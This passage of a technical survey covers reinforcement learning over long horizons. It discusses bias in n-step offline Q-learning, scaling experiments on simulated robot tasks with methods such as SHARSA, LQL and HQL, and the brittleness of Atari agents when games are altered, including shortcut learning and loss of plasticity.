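The lock is an extreme example of a bias that affects offline learning in general. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), n-step returns can give biased values when the policy that produced the data differs from the one the agent is trying to learn. One response is to treat the observed rewards as a bound instead of a target. In a deterministic task, bad actions can make a recorded run worse than the best possible one but not better, so its return is a lower bound on the true value. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) builds on inequalities of this kind and adds a penalty when the network's values violate them. Xu and colleagues instead use the recorded actions to choose the length of each target, and their method had lower errors on the lock than either fixed length.

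### How fundamental is the limit?

Park and colleagues describe long horizons as a fundamental barrier to scaling up offline reinforcement learning, but their discussion of the lock is more cautious. They write that error accumulation "may be a fundamental factor" and acknowledge that a 1-step agent with a much larger network and a very low learning rate might still find the best policy. No experiment could rule out every such setting. Their practical conclusion, that 1-step learning needs too much computing power and tuning as the horizon grows, is weaker but better supported.

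The blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, which discusses the same experiments, goes further and calls the accumulation of bias "a fundamental limitation that is unique to Q-learning". It contrasts Q-learning with the training of language models, where the target is the next word of a real text instead of another prediction. The post argues that n-step returns reduce the problem only by a constant factor. With 64-step targets, a lock of 262,144 states would again need a chain of 4,096 bootstrapped predictions. But the post allows that a solution may already exist and that nobody has tested it hard enough.

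Bootstrapping doesn't have to fail on the lock. As in the three-state chain, a program that kept the values in a table could compute them all exactly in a single pass by working backwards from the goal and updating the wrong actions last. The errors build up because a network trained for a limited time, on steps in random order and with delayed targets, never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly.

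Mathematical results for Q-learning with tables show where a long horizon does require extra samples. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) studied problems with random transitions. A simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state and action in each round, so, as in the lock, the agent doesn't need to explore. They calculated how many samples Q-learning needs to bring every Q-value within a fixed distance of its true value.

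Apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible methods need a number of samples proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³, while Q-learning needs a number proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the best methods need about 1,000 times as many samples and Q-learning about 10,000 times as many. The worst case in the proof has only four states and two actions, so Q-learning can need these extra samples even on a small problem.

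When each state has only one action, however, 1-step learning matches the best possible rate, so bootstrapping one step at a time is not wasteful in itself. Li and colleagues attribute the extra samples Q-learning needs to overestimation. They also cite a variant with less random variation in its updates, which reaches the best rate with two or more actions too. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee for ordinary Q-learning to less demanding levels of accuracy and reach the same conclusion about the extra samples. They leave open whether a model-free method can be optimal in every case without using more memory.

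Other results suggest that a long horizon need not make learning much harder. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) covers tasks whose states can be listed in a table and whose total reward per episode is at most 1. Researchers had conjectured that the number of episodes needed to find a good policy must grow at least in proportion to the horizon. An earlier algorithm had refuted this, but it took exponential computing time. Zhang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

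Park and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think the problem may be solvable. But it doesn't carry over directly to DQN on the lock, because the algorithm isn't a form of Q-learning. It estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. The number of episodes it needs also grows with the number of states, and every extra step in the lock adds a state. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes similar results for some non-tabular problems, in which the transitions are a weighted combination of known ones. That assumption is still much stronger than any that DQN relies on.

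*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies learning from recorded data when the value of every policy is an exact weighted sum of d known features and the data cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. Ordinary supervised learning needs only a moderate number of examples under these conditions, but the paper proves that any offline algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value of a policy over a horizon of H steps. With eight features, that is about a million samples for a horizon of 10 and a trillion for a horizon of 20.

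In these worst cases, errors multiply from one step to the next instead of adding up as in the lock. The limit holds for every algorithm, so a better loss function or a longer target can't remove it. Wang and colleagues conclude that offline learning needs stronger conditions, such as data close to what the policy would produce. The lock's data meet a stronger condition by including every state and action, so this theorem can't explain why the 1-step agent failed there.

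## Robot tasks with a billion recorded steps: more data is not enough

The combination lock is an artificial task, so a method that fails on it might still work on practical ones. In the same study, Park and colleagues therefore ran a much larger experiment with simulated robots to test whether offline methods can master hard tasks given enough data. Their largest datasets held a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size.

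### Four tasks with most difficulties removed

The four tasks come from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks for offline learning. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes to specified places. In two others, the arm solves Lights Out, a puzzle where pressing a button also flips its neighbours. One version has a grid of 20 buttons and the other has 24. In the fourth task, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze, which can take thousands of steps.

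The agent receives a goal and must reach it in as few steps as possible. The reward indicates only whether it has reached the goal. Scripts generated the recordings without using the test goals. The arm moved random cubes to random places or pressed random buttons, and the humanoid walked to random points. The agent therefore has to assemble its route from pieces of behaviour recorded for other purposes.

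Park and colleagues removed several difficulties that a real robot would face. The networks received exact positions instead of camera images, both for the current state and for the goal. They also dropped test goals that might require the agent to handle situations unlike those in the data. As with the lock, the agent did not have to explore.

They tested four standard methods:

- Flow BC imitates the recorded actions (BC stands for behavioural cloning) with a type of network that can represent several different good actions.
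- SAC+BC is an actor-critic method with 1-step Bellman targets and a penalty for straying from the recorded actions.
- IQL (implicit Q-learning) also bootstraps, but estimates the best achievable value from recorded actions alone.
- CRL (contrastive reinforcement learning) does not bootstrap. It trains a network to tell states that a recording later reached from randomly chosen ones.

The table gives success rates after 5 million updates, averaged over five test goals. The first three columns are for a billion recorded steps and the last is for 100 million. The bottom five methods are fixes that shorten the horizon.

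| Method | 20-button puzzle | 24-button puzzle | Eight cubes | Giant humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| SAC+BC | 16% | 16% | 0% | 36% |
| IQL | 19% | 12% | 0% | 17% |
| CRL | 19% | 12% | 0% | 76% |
| SAC+BC with n-step targets | 71% | 36% | 0% | 91% |
| Two-level imitation | 5% | 4% | 27% | 27% |
| HIQL (IQL with a two-level policy) | 10% | 10% | 22% | 76% |
| SHARSA | 96% | 71% | 21% | 53% |
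| Double SHARSA | 98% | 72% | 16% | 68% |

None of the standard methods solved the eight-cube task with any amount of data. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded 17 per cent of the time with a million steps and 16 per cent with a billion. The puzzle's success rate is an average over five goals. With a billion steps, IQL reached the first goal in 97 per cent of attempts and never reached the other four. In the maze, more data did help SAC+BC, whose success rate rose from 3 per cent with a million steps to 36 per cent with 100 million.

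Larger networks weren't enough either. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, which took eight days per run. Some scores rose, but they often levelled off or fell again, and the eight-cube task remained unsolved. Transformers, other types of policy, lower learning rates and ten critics instead of two did not fix the problem. Larger batches and five times as many updates helped in the maze but not on the other three tasks. The team acknowledges that an even larger network with a lower learning rate might do better, but they lacked the resources to try one.

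### Do the recordings contain a solution?

These failures would mean little if the recordings lacked the information needed to succeed, but Park and colleagues give two reasons to think they contain it. First, the standard methods generally improved with more data on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, using recordings from the same scripts. Second, some of the repairs did well on the full-size tasks, with up to 98 per cent success on the 20-button puzzle.

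The argument is strongest for that puzzle and weakest for the eight cubes. Success with two cubes shows that the scripts record useful movements, but the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of cubes. The dataset stays at a billion steps. The best score on eight cubes, 36 per cent for SHARSA with 100 million steps, came almost entirely from three of the five goals.

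In the cube and puzzle tasks, a billion recorded steps amount to about 10 million separate actions, such as pressing a button or moving a cube. Twenty-four buttons have 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, on-off patterns, so the recordings can't include them all, and the agent has to generalise to patterns it has never seen.

### Longer targets and two-level policies

The simplest fix is to train SAC+BC with n-step targets, which cover 50 recorded steps in the cube and maze tasks and 25 in the puzzles. This raised its score on the 20-button puzzle from 16 to 71 per cent. Nothing else about the training objective or network size changed, so the rise is good evidence that long chains of bootstrapped predictions were limiting SAC+BC's performance. On the eight-cube task, however, SAC+BC still scored 0 with n-step targets.

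Park and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to the policy. Even with perfect Q-values, a network must learn which movement suits each combination of position and distant goal. A two-level policy splits this job: the upper level sets a subgoal, a state the robot should reach 25 or 50 steps later, and the lower level produces the movements that lead there. Trained by imitation alone, without a value function, a two-level policy scored 27 per cent on eight cubes, while a one-level policy scored 0.

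SHARSA adds a value function to two-level imitation:

1. The upper network learns to propose subgoals that resemble the states the recordings reached n steps later.
2. A second network learns the value of each subgoal w on the way to the final goal g.
3. At each decision, the upper network proposes 32 subgoals and the agent keeps the one with the highest value.
4. The lower network imitates the recorded movements that led to such a subgoal.

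The target for the second network is

$$Q(s_t, s_{t+n}, g) \leftarrow \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}, g)$$

where the recorded state s_{t+n} plays the part of the subgoal, and V is the average value of the subgoals that the recordings went on to reach. An eight-cube episode of 1,500 steps thus needs a chain of only 30 predictions.

Like SARSA, SHARSA has no maximum in its target, so it is not strictly Q-learning and avoids overestimation bias. The agent picks the best option only when it acts. Replacing the SARSA values with IQL's, which are meant to estimate the best achievable value, brought no improvement.

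Double SHARSA makes a similar choice among 32 candidate movements at the lower level. SHARSA and Double SHARSA were the only methods with substantial scores on all four tasks, but neither mastered all of them. More data could also lower scores, as on eight cubes, where SHARSA fell from 36 per cent with 100 million steps to 21 per cent with a billion.

### Several actions as one decision

Q-chunking, which Qiyang Li, Zhiyuan Zhou and Sergey Levine introduced in 2025, treats several consecutive actions as one decision. This shortens the chain of bootstrapped updates without the subgoals that two-level policies need. With chunks of five actions, the critic estimates Q(s, a₁, …, a₅), and its target adds up the five observed rewards before bootstrapping.

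This resembles a 5-step return but avoids its bias, because the later actions are part of the decision being evaluated. If one of them is bad, the low value is assigned to that chunk. The drawbacks are that the agent must carry out all five actions before it can react to anything, and that it has many more options to choose from. An action has 5 numbers for the robot arm and 21 for the humanoid, so a chunk of eight actions has 40 numbers for the arm and 168 for the humanoid.

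The results reflect this difference. Abraham and colleagues compared the same type of policy with and without chunks of five actions. Chunking raised success from 18 to 94 per cent with two cubes and from 9 to 35 per cent with three, but lowered it from 40 to 15 per cent for a humanoid in a medium-sized maze. With chunks of eight, Xu and colleagues measured 100 per cent success with two cubes and 0 for the humanoid in both the medium and the giant maze. Their agent chose the best of only four sampled chunks, and they expect a wider search to help.

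### Using recorded routes as bounds

Long-Horizon Q-Learning (LQL), which Abraham and colleagues published in May 2026, keeps the 1-step target and adds penalties that compare values many steps apart. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, rewards are not discounted, and a recording goes from state A to state B in ten steps.

If the value at B is −20, an agent at A can collect at least −30 by following the recording to B and then acting well. An estimate of −50 for the recorded action at A is too low, so the penalty pushes it up. An estimate of −25 brings no penalty, because there may be a quicker route than the recorded one.

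The same route also limits the values at its end. If the best value at A is −40, the recorded action at B can't be worth −12. An agent could otherwise walk from A to B and collect −22 in total, which beats the supposed best. The second penalty pushes the estimate at B down. In symbols, with G as the discounted reward observed between steps k and ℓ, the lower-bound penalty is

$$\Big[\,G_{k:\ell}+\gamma^{\ell-k}\max_{a}Q(s_\ell,a;\theta^-)-Q(s_k,a_k;\theta)\Big]_+^2$$

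where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. For robots, whose actions are continuous, the maximum is the value of the action that the agent's policy would choose. Both penalties reuse values that the program has already computed for the 1-step targets, and they slowed training by only about 5 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues tested the method in the giant humanoid maze with 100 million recorded steps, followed by practice in the simulator. The 1-step agent never reached a goal. With n-step targets, success was 38 per cent for n = 4 and fell steadily to 6 per cent for n = 64. LQL reached 75.7 per cent using stretches of 64 steps. The rewards in this maze are never positive, so a correct value cannot be positive. In 14 of 15 runs, the 1-step agent's average value rose above zero and grew past 900, while LQL's values stayed in the possible range.

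The bounds hold exactly only if the same action always has the same result. If chance affects the result, a lucky recording would set the lower bound too high. With random noise added to the robots' movements, LQL still did at least as well as 1-step learning.

### Learning short stretches first

Every method so far draws its training examples in no particular order, so an early state often bootstraps from a later one whose value is still wrong. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, published a method in September that fixes the order. It applies to tasks where the agent must reach a given state, and it defines the value of getting from s to g as γ raised to the number of steps. The value of a route through a midpoint w is then a product:

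$$V(s,g)=V(s,w)\cdot V(w,g)$$

The program repeatedly halves a recorded stretch until only single steps remain, each with the known value γ. It then trains the network on stretches of two steps, then four, and so on up to the whole stretch. An 8-step stretch takes three rounds and a 4,096-step stretch takes 12, whereas 1-step learning needs a chain of about 4,096 predictions.

The tree lets long stretches start from values that training has already corrected, so they take less time to learn. When Jeon and Lee trained on long stretches before short ones, success in the giant humanoid maze fell from 93 to 18 per cent, which supports this explanation. Cutting at random points instead of the middle made almost no difference. The tree does not reduce the number of errors that can add up, because a stretch of 4,096 steps still has 4,095 joins and the network may fit each of them imperfectly.

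Products along a recording give the length of the recorded route, which may be a detour. A second loss therefore uses n-step targets with goals from other recordings and gives more weight to underestimates, which biases the network towards shorter routes. In tests on ten standard tasks, average success fell from 68 to 45 per cent without this loss, and to 39 per cent without the recursive order.

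With a billion steps, the method scored 93 per cent in the giant maze, 100 per cent on the 20-button puzzle and 87 per cent on the 24-button puzzle. No method in the study by Park and colleagues reached the fifth goal of the 24-button puzzle. A method that always failed that goal could average at most 80 per cent over the five goals, so a score of 87 per cent shows that the recordings contained enough information to reach it.

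Jeon and Lee's scores for the older standard methods match those that Park and colleagues recorded after 1 million updates instead of 5 million, which makes the new method look somewhat better by comparison. For example, Jeon and Lee list SHARSA at 55 per cent on the 24-button puzzle, although it reached 71 per cent with longer training. Their own method did worse than SHARSA on cubes, scoring 37 per cent against SHARSA's 74 per cent with four cubes and 5 per cent against 15 per cent with eight. Their method also assumes that actions have predictable results, because when chance affects the results, the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

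### Extending a target only through good actions

A fixed n-step target follows every recorded action, good or bad. Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, decides at each recorded action whether to continue. The program samples four alternative actions from a network that imitates the data. If the critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best of the four, the gate opens (c = 1) and the target continues through that action. Otherwise the gate stays closed (c = 0) and the target bootstraps there. Working backwards along the recording, the program computes

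$$Y_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})+\gamma\,c_{t+1}\big(Y_{t+1}-Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)$$

where V is the value of the best sampled action. The first two terms are the ordinary 1-step target. The last term, which counts only if the gate is open, adds whatever the rest of the recording has revealed beyond the critic's current estimate.

Older corrections for off-policy data compare how likely the two policies are to take an action. Modern robot policies often can't provide these probabilities because they generate actions without calculating them. The gate only needs to compare Q-values, and Xu and colleagues show that it is a limiting case of the older corrections.

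They tested it on six groups of OGBench tasks, each with five goals. The agents trained for a million updates on recordings, then for another million while practising in the simulator.

| Method | Six groups, recordings only | Six groups, after practice | Giant humanoid maze, recordings only | Giant humanoid maze, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQL | 40% | 74% | 10% | 28% |
| HQL with action chunks | 41% | 81% | 0% | 29% |
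| LQL | 34% | 62% | 12% | 26% |
| Q-chunking | 21% | 45% | 0% | 0% |

An otherwise identical agent whose gate was always open did worst among the methods without chunks or penalties, so extending targets indiscriminately is harmful. HQL extended surprisingly few of its targets. It left 77 per cent at one step, extended 17 per cent to two steps and extended 6 per cent to three to six steps.

Those shares are close to what chance would produce. If a recorded action is no better or worse than the four sampled actions, it has a one-in-five chance of being the best of the five. Then 80 per cent of targets would stay at one step and 16 per cent would extend to two. The gate opened only slightly more often than it would for typical recorded actions. It may still have opened for the right actions, and the natural way to test this would be to compare it with a gate that opens at random equally often.

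### Why LQL scored 76 per cent in May and 26 per cent in November

Both papers tested LQL in the giant humanoid maze, with networks of the same size and the same number of updates, but they differed in other ways:

| | Abraham and colleagues, May | Xu and colleagues, November |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | 100 million | 4 million |
| Q-values trained per update | 8,192 | 512 |
| Actions sampled per decision | 16 | 4 |
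| Discount factor | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| LQL's success rate | 75.7% | 26% |

The May agent had 25 times as much data as the November agent, trained on 16 times as many values per update and chose from four times as many actions. A faulty reimplementation is an unlikely explanation, because the two papers report similar scores on other tasks. LQL scored 36 per cent in May and 35 per cent in November with three cubes, and 96 per cent and 86 per cent in the medium humanoid maze.

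Neither paper varied these settings one at a time in the giant maze, so how much each contributed is unknown. On other tasks, Abraham and colleagues found that longer stretches helped as long as the number of stretches per update stayed the same. When the total budget was fixed instead, longer stretches sometimes hurt, probably because each update drew on fewer recordings. A budget of 512 values, for example, would allow only eight stretches of 64 steps. Under the November conditions, HQL scored 28 per cent in the giant maze, about the same as LQL. Nobody has tested HQL with the larger budget, so LQL's 75.7 per cent is not evidence that it is the better method.

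Results for n-step targets vary just as widely. Park and colleagues measured 91 per cent in this maze with 50-step targets, while Abraham and colleagues measured 6 per cent with 64-step targets, both using 100 million recorded steps. Park's agent had wider networks, more updates, training on many goals at once, and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.995. At a distance of 2,000 steps, one step more or less changes the value by 0.14 points with the higher factor and by 0.00004 with the lower one. A single score in this maze is therefore weak evidence about a method unless the settings are known.

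### Imitation needs help on long tasks too

If bootstrapping were the only obstacle, imitation should cope well with long tasks, because it trains on recorded actions rather than predictions. To study imitation under controlled conditions, Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built OCBench, a set of 28 tasks for a robot arm that includes stacking discs as in the Tower of Hanoi. Scripts generate demonstrations that share three properties with human ones: they stay close to a narrow path, each movement depends on earlier ones, and the strategy varies from one demonstration to the next. A single graphics processor can produce up to 200,000 steps a second, so a network can train on new examples indefinitely.

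On two of these tasks, imitation that chose one action at a time almost always failed, even with this unlimited supply of data, while imitation that chose 25 actions at once, half a second of movement, did far better. On one task, agents trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than agents trained on 10,000 from the same script, and the effect persisted with a network four times as large. Park and Levine offer several hypotheses but no definite explanation.

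Bootstrapped targets can't be the cause of these failures, since imitation doesn't use them. Small mistakes in the robot's movements may lead it into situations its data doesn't cover. An agent that learns Q-values and then imitates good actions can have the same problem, even if its Q-values are accurate.

In theory, learning values should have an advantage over imitation when the data are poor. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes it as widely understood that offline reinforcement learning can find good policies in bad data, where imitation can't. The most direct test here compares SHARSA with two-level imitation, because SHARSA is the same method plus a value function. Adding the value function raised success from 5 to 96 per cent on the 20-button puzzle and from 4 to 71 per cent on the 24-button one.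 It did not help with eight cubes and a billion steps, where the two methods scored 21 and 27 per cent.

On OCBench, Xu and colleagues compared ways of learning values. Eight tasks lasted up to 5,000 steps, and every method acted in chunks of 25. HQL averaged 82 per cent after practice, compared with 53 per cent for 100-step targets and 46 per cent for 200-step targets. On a puzzle with nine switches, HQL scored 91 per cent and the better of the other two scored 15 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the large gaps are more reliable than the small ones.

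### What "not yet scalable" covers

*Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a post by Seohong Park, defines scalability narrowly as the ability to solve longer and harder problems with more data, computing power and time. Learning more tasks of similar difficulty doesn't count. He believes that current methods lack this ability for problems of more than about 100 meaningful decisions, a figure he offers as a rough guess.

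The claim also covers only off-policy learning with bootstrapped targets, especially 1-step ones. Several of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning used other methods. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, used PPO, an on-policy method that learns from fresh games played by the current policy. On-policy methods are also the most common way to train language models to reason. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero relied on tree search, and MuZero did not use bootstrapped targets for board games.

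Park presents the lack of an off-policy success on this scale as anecdotal evidence. It is weak evidence because, as he points out, new data are easy to collect for games and language models, so researchers there had little reason to reuse old data. Off-policy learning matters most for physical robots, where every attempt takes time and often needs a person to reset the machine. One off-policy method taught a four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes.

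The robot experiments are stronger evidence, but they don't isolate the horizon as the cause. One-level imitation, which uses no Bellman target, failed on eight cubes as completely as SAC+BC, and n-step targets left the score at 0. Jeon and Lee add that the cube tasks are shorter than the giant maze, where their method does well, so the difficulty of the cubes "does not stem solely from horizon length". The dataset averages about 100 steps per action, so moving eight cubes once each takes around 800 steps but only eight meaningful decisions, far fewer than the 100 in Park's estimate. The number of possible arrangements or the precision of the movements may matter more than the length.

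Offline reinforcement learning often does worse than imitation, and the usual explanation is that its value estimates are inaccurate. Some of the same researchers questioned this explanation in an earlier paper, *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024). They pointed to how well the policy copes with unfamiliar states as a separate problem.

Another objection is that the scaling study allowed no practice. In Xu and colleagues' tests, HQL reached the goal in a giant maze for a four-legged robot 1 per cent of the time after learning from recordings, and 87 per cent after practising. The recordings and practice together totalled at most a few million steps. For tasks like this one, a modest amount of the agent's own experience may help more than a much larger set of recordings.

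LQL and HQL are off-policy methods with bootstrapped targets, and most of HQL's targets cover a single step. Their results are evidence against the idea that such methods must fail on long tasks, but they are compatible with Park's "not yet", which he meant as a call for better algorithms. Neither paper tested its method on a billion recorded steps or on eight cubes.

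## Atari games altered after training: what happens when the environment changes

The simulated robots were tested in the same environment that had produced their recordings. Outside the laboratory, conditions change even when no one intends harm. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cooling-system controller that has to handle new weather patterns and drifting sensors.

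An agent with fixed weights can only apply what it learned in the original environment, while one that keeps training can adapt as long as its network can still learn. Atari experiments have found that both kinds of agent can fail, for different reasons.

### Easier games, lower scores

In an early test, *Schema Networks* (2017) trained the actor-critic method A3C on standard Breakout and then ran it, without further training, on variations such as one with the paddle raised a few pixels. The paper's own method, which learns a causal model of how objects affect one another, beat A3C on every variation. It scored 36 points on standard Breakout and 41 with the raised paddle.

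*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) tested DQN on the alternative modes and difficulty settings built into Atari games and found that it performed poorly on them. The paper also tried regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Researchers rarely used regularisation with Q-learning, but it helped when DQN trained further in a new mode.

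Many of these variations made the games harder, so a lower score didn't necessarily mean the agent had learned the wrong thing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They had no source code for the games, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while the game ran. In Pong, for example, their program froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was moving towards the agent.

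The researchers tested DQN, three later Q-learning agents (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and the actor-critic agent IMPALA on 32 variations of 17 games. Most agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and none had trained on the altered ones. The researchers also tested human volunteers online on 15 of the variations and analysed the results of 128 volunteers. Each volunteer practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The table gives typical scores for nine of these games.

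| Game and change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes as the ball approaches the agent | 19 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
| Breakout: new colour for paddle and ball | 123 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Boxing: new colour for the player | 92 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 5,431 | 198 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
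| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 | 268 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 | 475 | 238 | 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 997 | 674 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 59,269 | 50,838 | 2,436 | 2,937 |

DQN outscored the volunteers in 14 of the 15 original games but scored lower than they did in 13 of the 15 altered ones. The other agents mostly did badly too. Even IMPALA, which held up best of the six, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

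The team chose these 15 changes partly because most agents failed on them, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary change hurts performance. But DQN's score also fell in 13 of the 17 variations not used in the human study. It rose in the other four, and rose most in Star Gunner, from 59,269 to 235,031, when the flying enemies stood still.

How much a change helps or hurts an agent has little to do with how hard the game becomes. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, M-DQN scored 34 in the original, 40 in one version with stationary cars, and close to 0 in another. In Breakout, DQN did as well as before when all the bricks turned red, but lost nearly all of its score when the paddle and ball turned red.

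Agents trained on Kangaroo fail for a different reason when the monkeys are removed. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey, and the trained agents concentrated on punching. That was a sound way to collect reward in the original game, and the Q-values behind it may have been accurate. Without the monkeys, the agents had lost their main source of points, and they had never learned to go for the joey. Changing the paddle's colour in Breakout removes no source of points, so that failure must come from how the network processes the screen.

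### The wrong paddle in Pong

In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the two stay at nearly the same height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that an agent can learn to place its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a system relies on a cue that happens to work in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so it could never lose.

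A small calculation shows why training permits the shortcut. Suppose that, to value its actions correctly, the network must estimate the ball's height b, and that it does so with a weighted sum of the ball's height and the height e of the opponent's paddle:

$$\hat{b} = w_b\, b + w_e\, e$$

If the paddle's position e always equals the ball's position b in training, any two weights on them that add up to 1 give a perfect estimate. Using only the ball (weights of 1 and 0) produces the same predictions as using only the paddle (0 and 1), so the TD errors and the loss are also the same. If both weights start at 0, each training step changes them by the same amount, and they end at 0.5 each.

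If the opponent is frozen at height 20 while the ball passes at height 80, the estimate is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50, so the agent waits 30 pixels away from the ball. This kind of error could not have appeared during training, because the two heights always matched.

Inspecting the network doesn't easily reveal the problem either. Blüml and colleagues note that importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision, mark the ball and both paddles for a PPO agent playing Pong. Someone looking at such a map would probably conclude that the agent was tracking the ball properly.

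DQN's fall from 19 to −15 is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because a frozen opponent also creates combinations of positions that the network has never seen. Training on Pong does not always produce such a strong dependence. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6. An ordinary PPO agent fell from 18 to −15, but another PPO agent, whose input showed the objects with the background masked out, fell only from 18 to 12.

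### Were the volunteers doing the same task?

The human scores need careful interpretation because the volunteers could keep learning throughout the 15 minutes of the altered game, while the agents' weights were frozen. The volunteers also always played the original first, so some of their improvement may come from practice. And because they were beginners, their scores in several games were already low and had little room to fall. In altered Pong, they averaged −12 and DQN averaged −15, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

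People also start with knowledge that an Atari agent lacks. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) used a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key, open a door, and avoid spikes and angry pink slime. Most people understand the game at a glance. When the researchers replaced the objects with plain coloured blocks, players did worse and took much longer to reach the door after finding the key. In another version, the ladder looked like fire and the enemies looked like coins and ice cream.

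A volunteer who sees a red paddle in Breakout knows from years of experience that painting an object doesn't change what it does, but a Q-network that has seen only one paddle colour has no data from which to learn this. The study therefore doesn't compare how well people and agents generalise from the same experience. It does show that the altered games remained playable and that most became no harder, so difficulty can't explain most of the agents' failures. Blüml and colleagues draw a similar lesson about prior knowledge and recommend building more of it into agents.

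### The drop depends on the change

Two studies from October 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, used PPO instead of Q-learning. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that they run on graphics processors and anyone can edit the rules. On 15 of them, PPO agents again scored lower after most changes, including simplifications. But the researchers warn that some modifications alter a game's objective or its best strategy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret.

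*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) reports a much milder effect from ten other variations, including Breakout with gravity and Pong with an invisible opponent. A PPO agent that played from pixels lost 7 per cent of its score. The figure averages the middle half of the results, so a complete collapse in one or two games would hardly affect it.

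The same kind of agent performed 88 per cent worse when the team trimmed part of the empty border, which shifted the whole picture but left every object visible. Convolutional layers can detect a pattern anywhere on the screen, but the next layer of a standard Atari network has separate weights for each position, so a ball a few pixels further left reaches it through different connections.

Derstroff and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the agent a list of objects, with each position measured from the player's own character. If the picture moves by an amount d, an object at position p and a player at position q both move, and the difference stays the same:

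$$(p + d) - (q + d) = p - q$$

The shift therefore can't affect the agent's input. The table shows how much of its score each agent lost.

| Input to the agent | Ten altered games | Shifted picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7% | 88% |
| Objects, positions on the screen | 30% | 50% |
| Objects, positions relative to the player | 4% | about 1% |

The two object-based agents used the same transformer network, so the difference between them comes from the coordinates. Both read the objects' positions straight from the game's memory, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes a system would make if it had to find the objects in a camera image.

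### Agents that stop being able to learn

When a fixed agent fails on an altered game, further training often helps if the game changes only once. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) reports that, in most cases, an agent trained on one version of an Atari game had an advantage over a new agent when learning another version. Abbas and colleagues studied the effect of repeated changes.

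The experiments used Rainbow, a version of DQN that adds prioritised replay, n-step returns and several other improvements. It played five Atari games in a fixed order, with 20 million frames (about 93 hours of play) on each, and then started again from the first. It carried its weights and replay memory over from one game to the next. Other runs used ten games, and some lasted two billion frames and took 50 days.

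The agent learned each game reasonably well on the first visit. On later visits it usually learned more slowly and ended with a lower score, and in some games it eventually failed to improve at all. DQN showed the same decline in a cycle of ten games.

Rainbow relearned Alien less well than a new agent learns it, so it must have lost some of its ability to learn, which researchers call plasticity. Forgetting alone can't explain the result, because an agent that had forgotten everything about Alien could still learn it as well as a new agent. Ordinary training also shifts the data as the agent's behaviour changes, but switching games does so far more abruptly.

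Abbas and colleagues then measured how much the network's weights changed. On the tenth visit to Alien, they changed only 20 per cent as much as on the first, compared with 75 per cent for an agent that had played nothing but Alien. Rainbow's training loss had meanwhile grown, so the weights were changing little despite a large error. In the combination lock, by contrast, small TD errors could hide large value errors.

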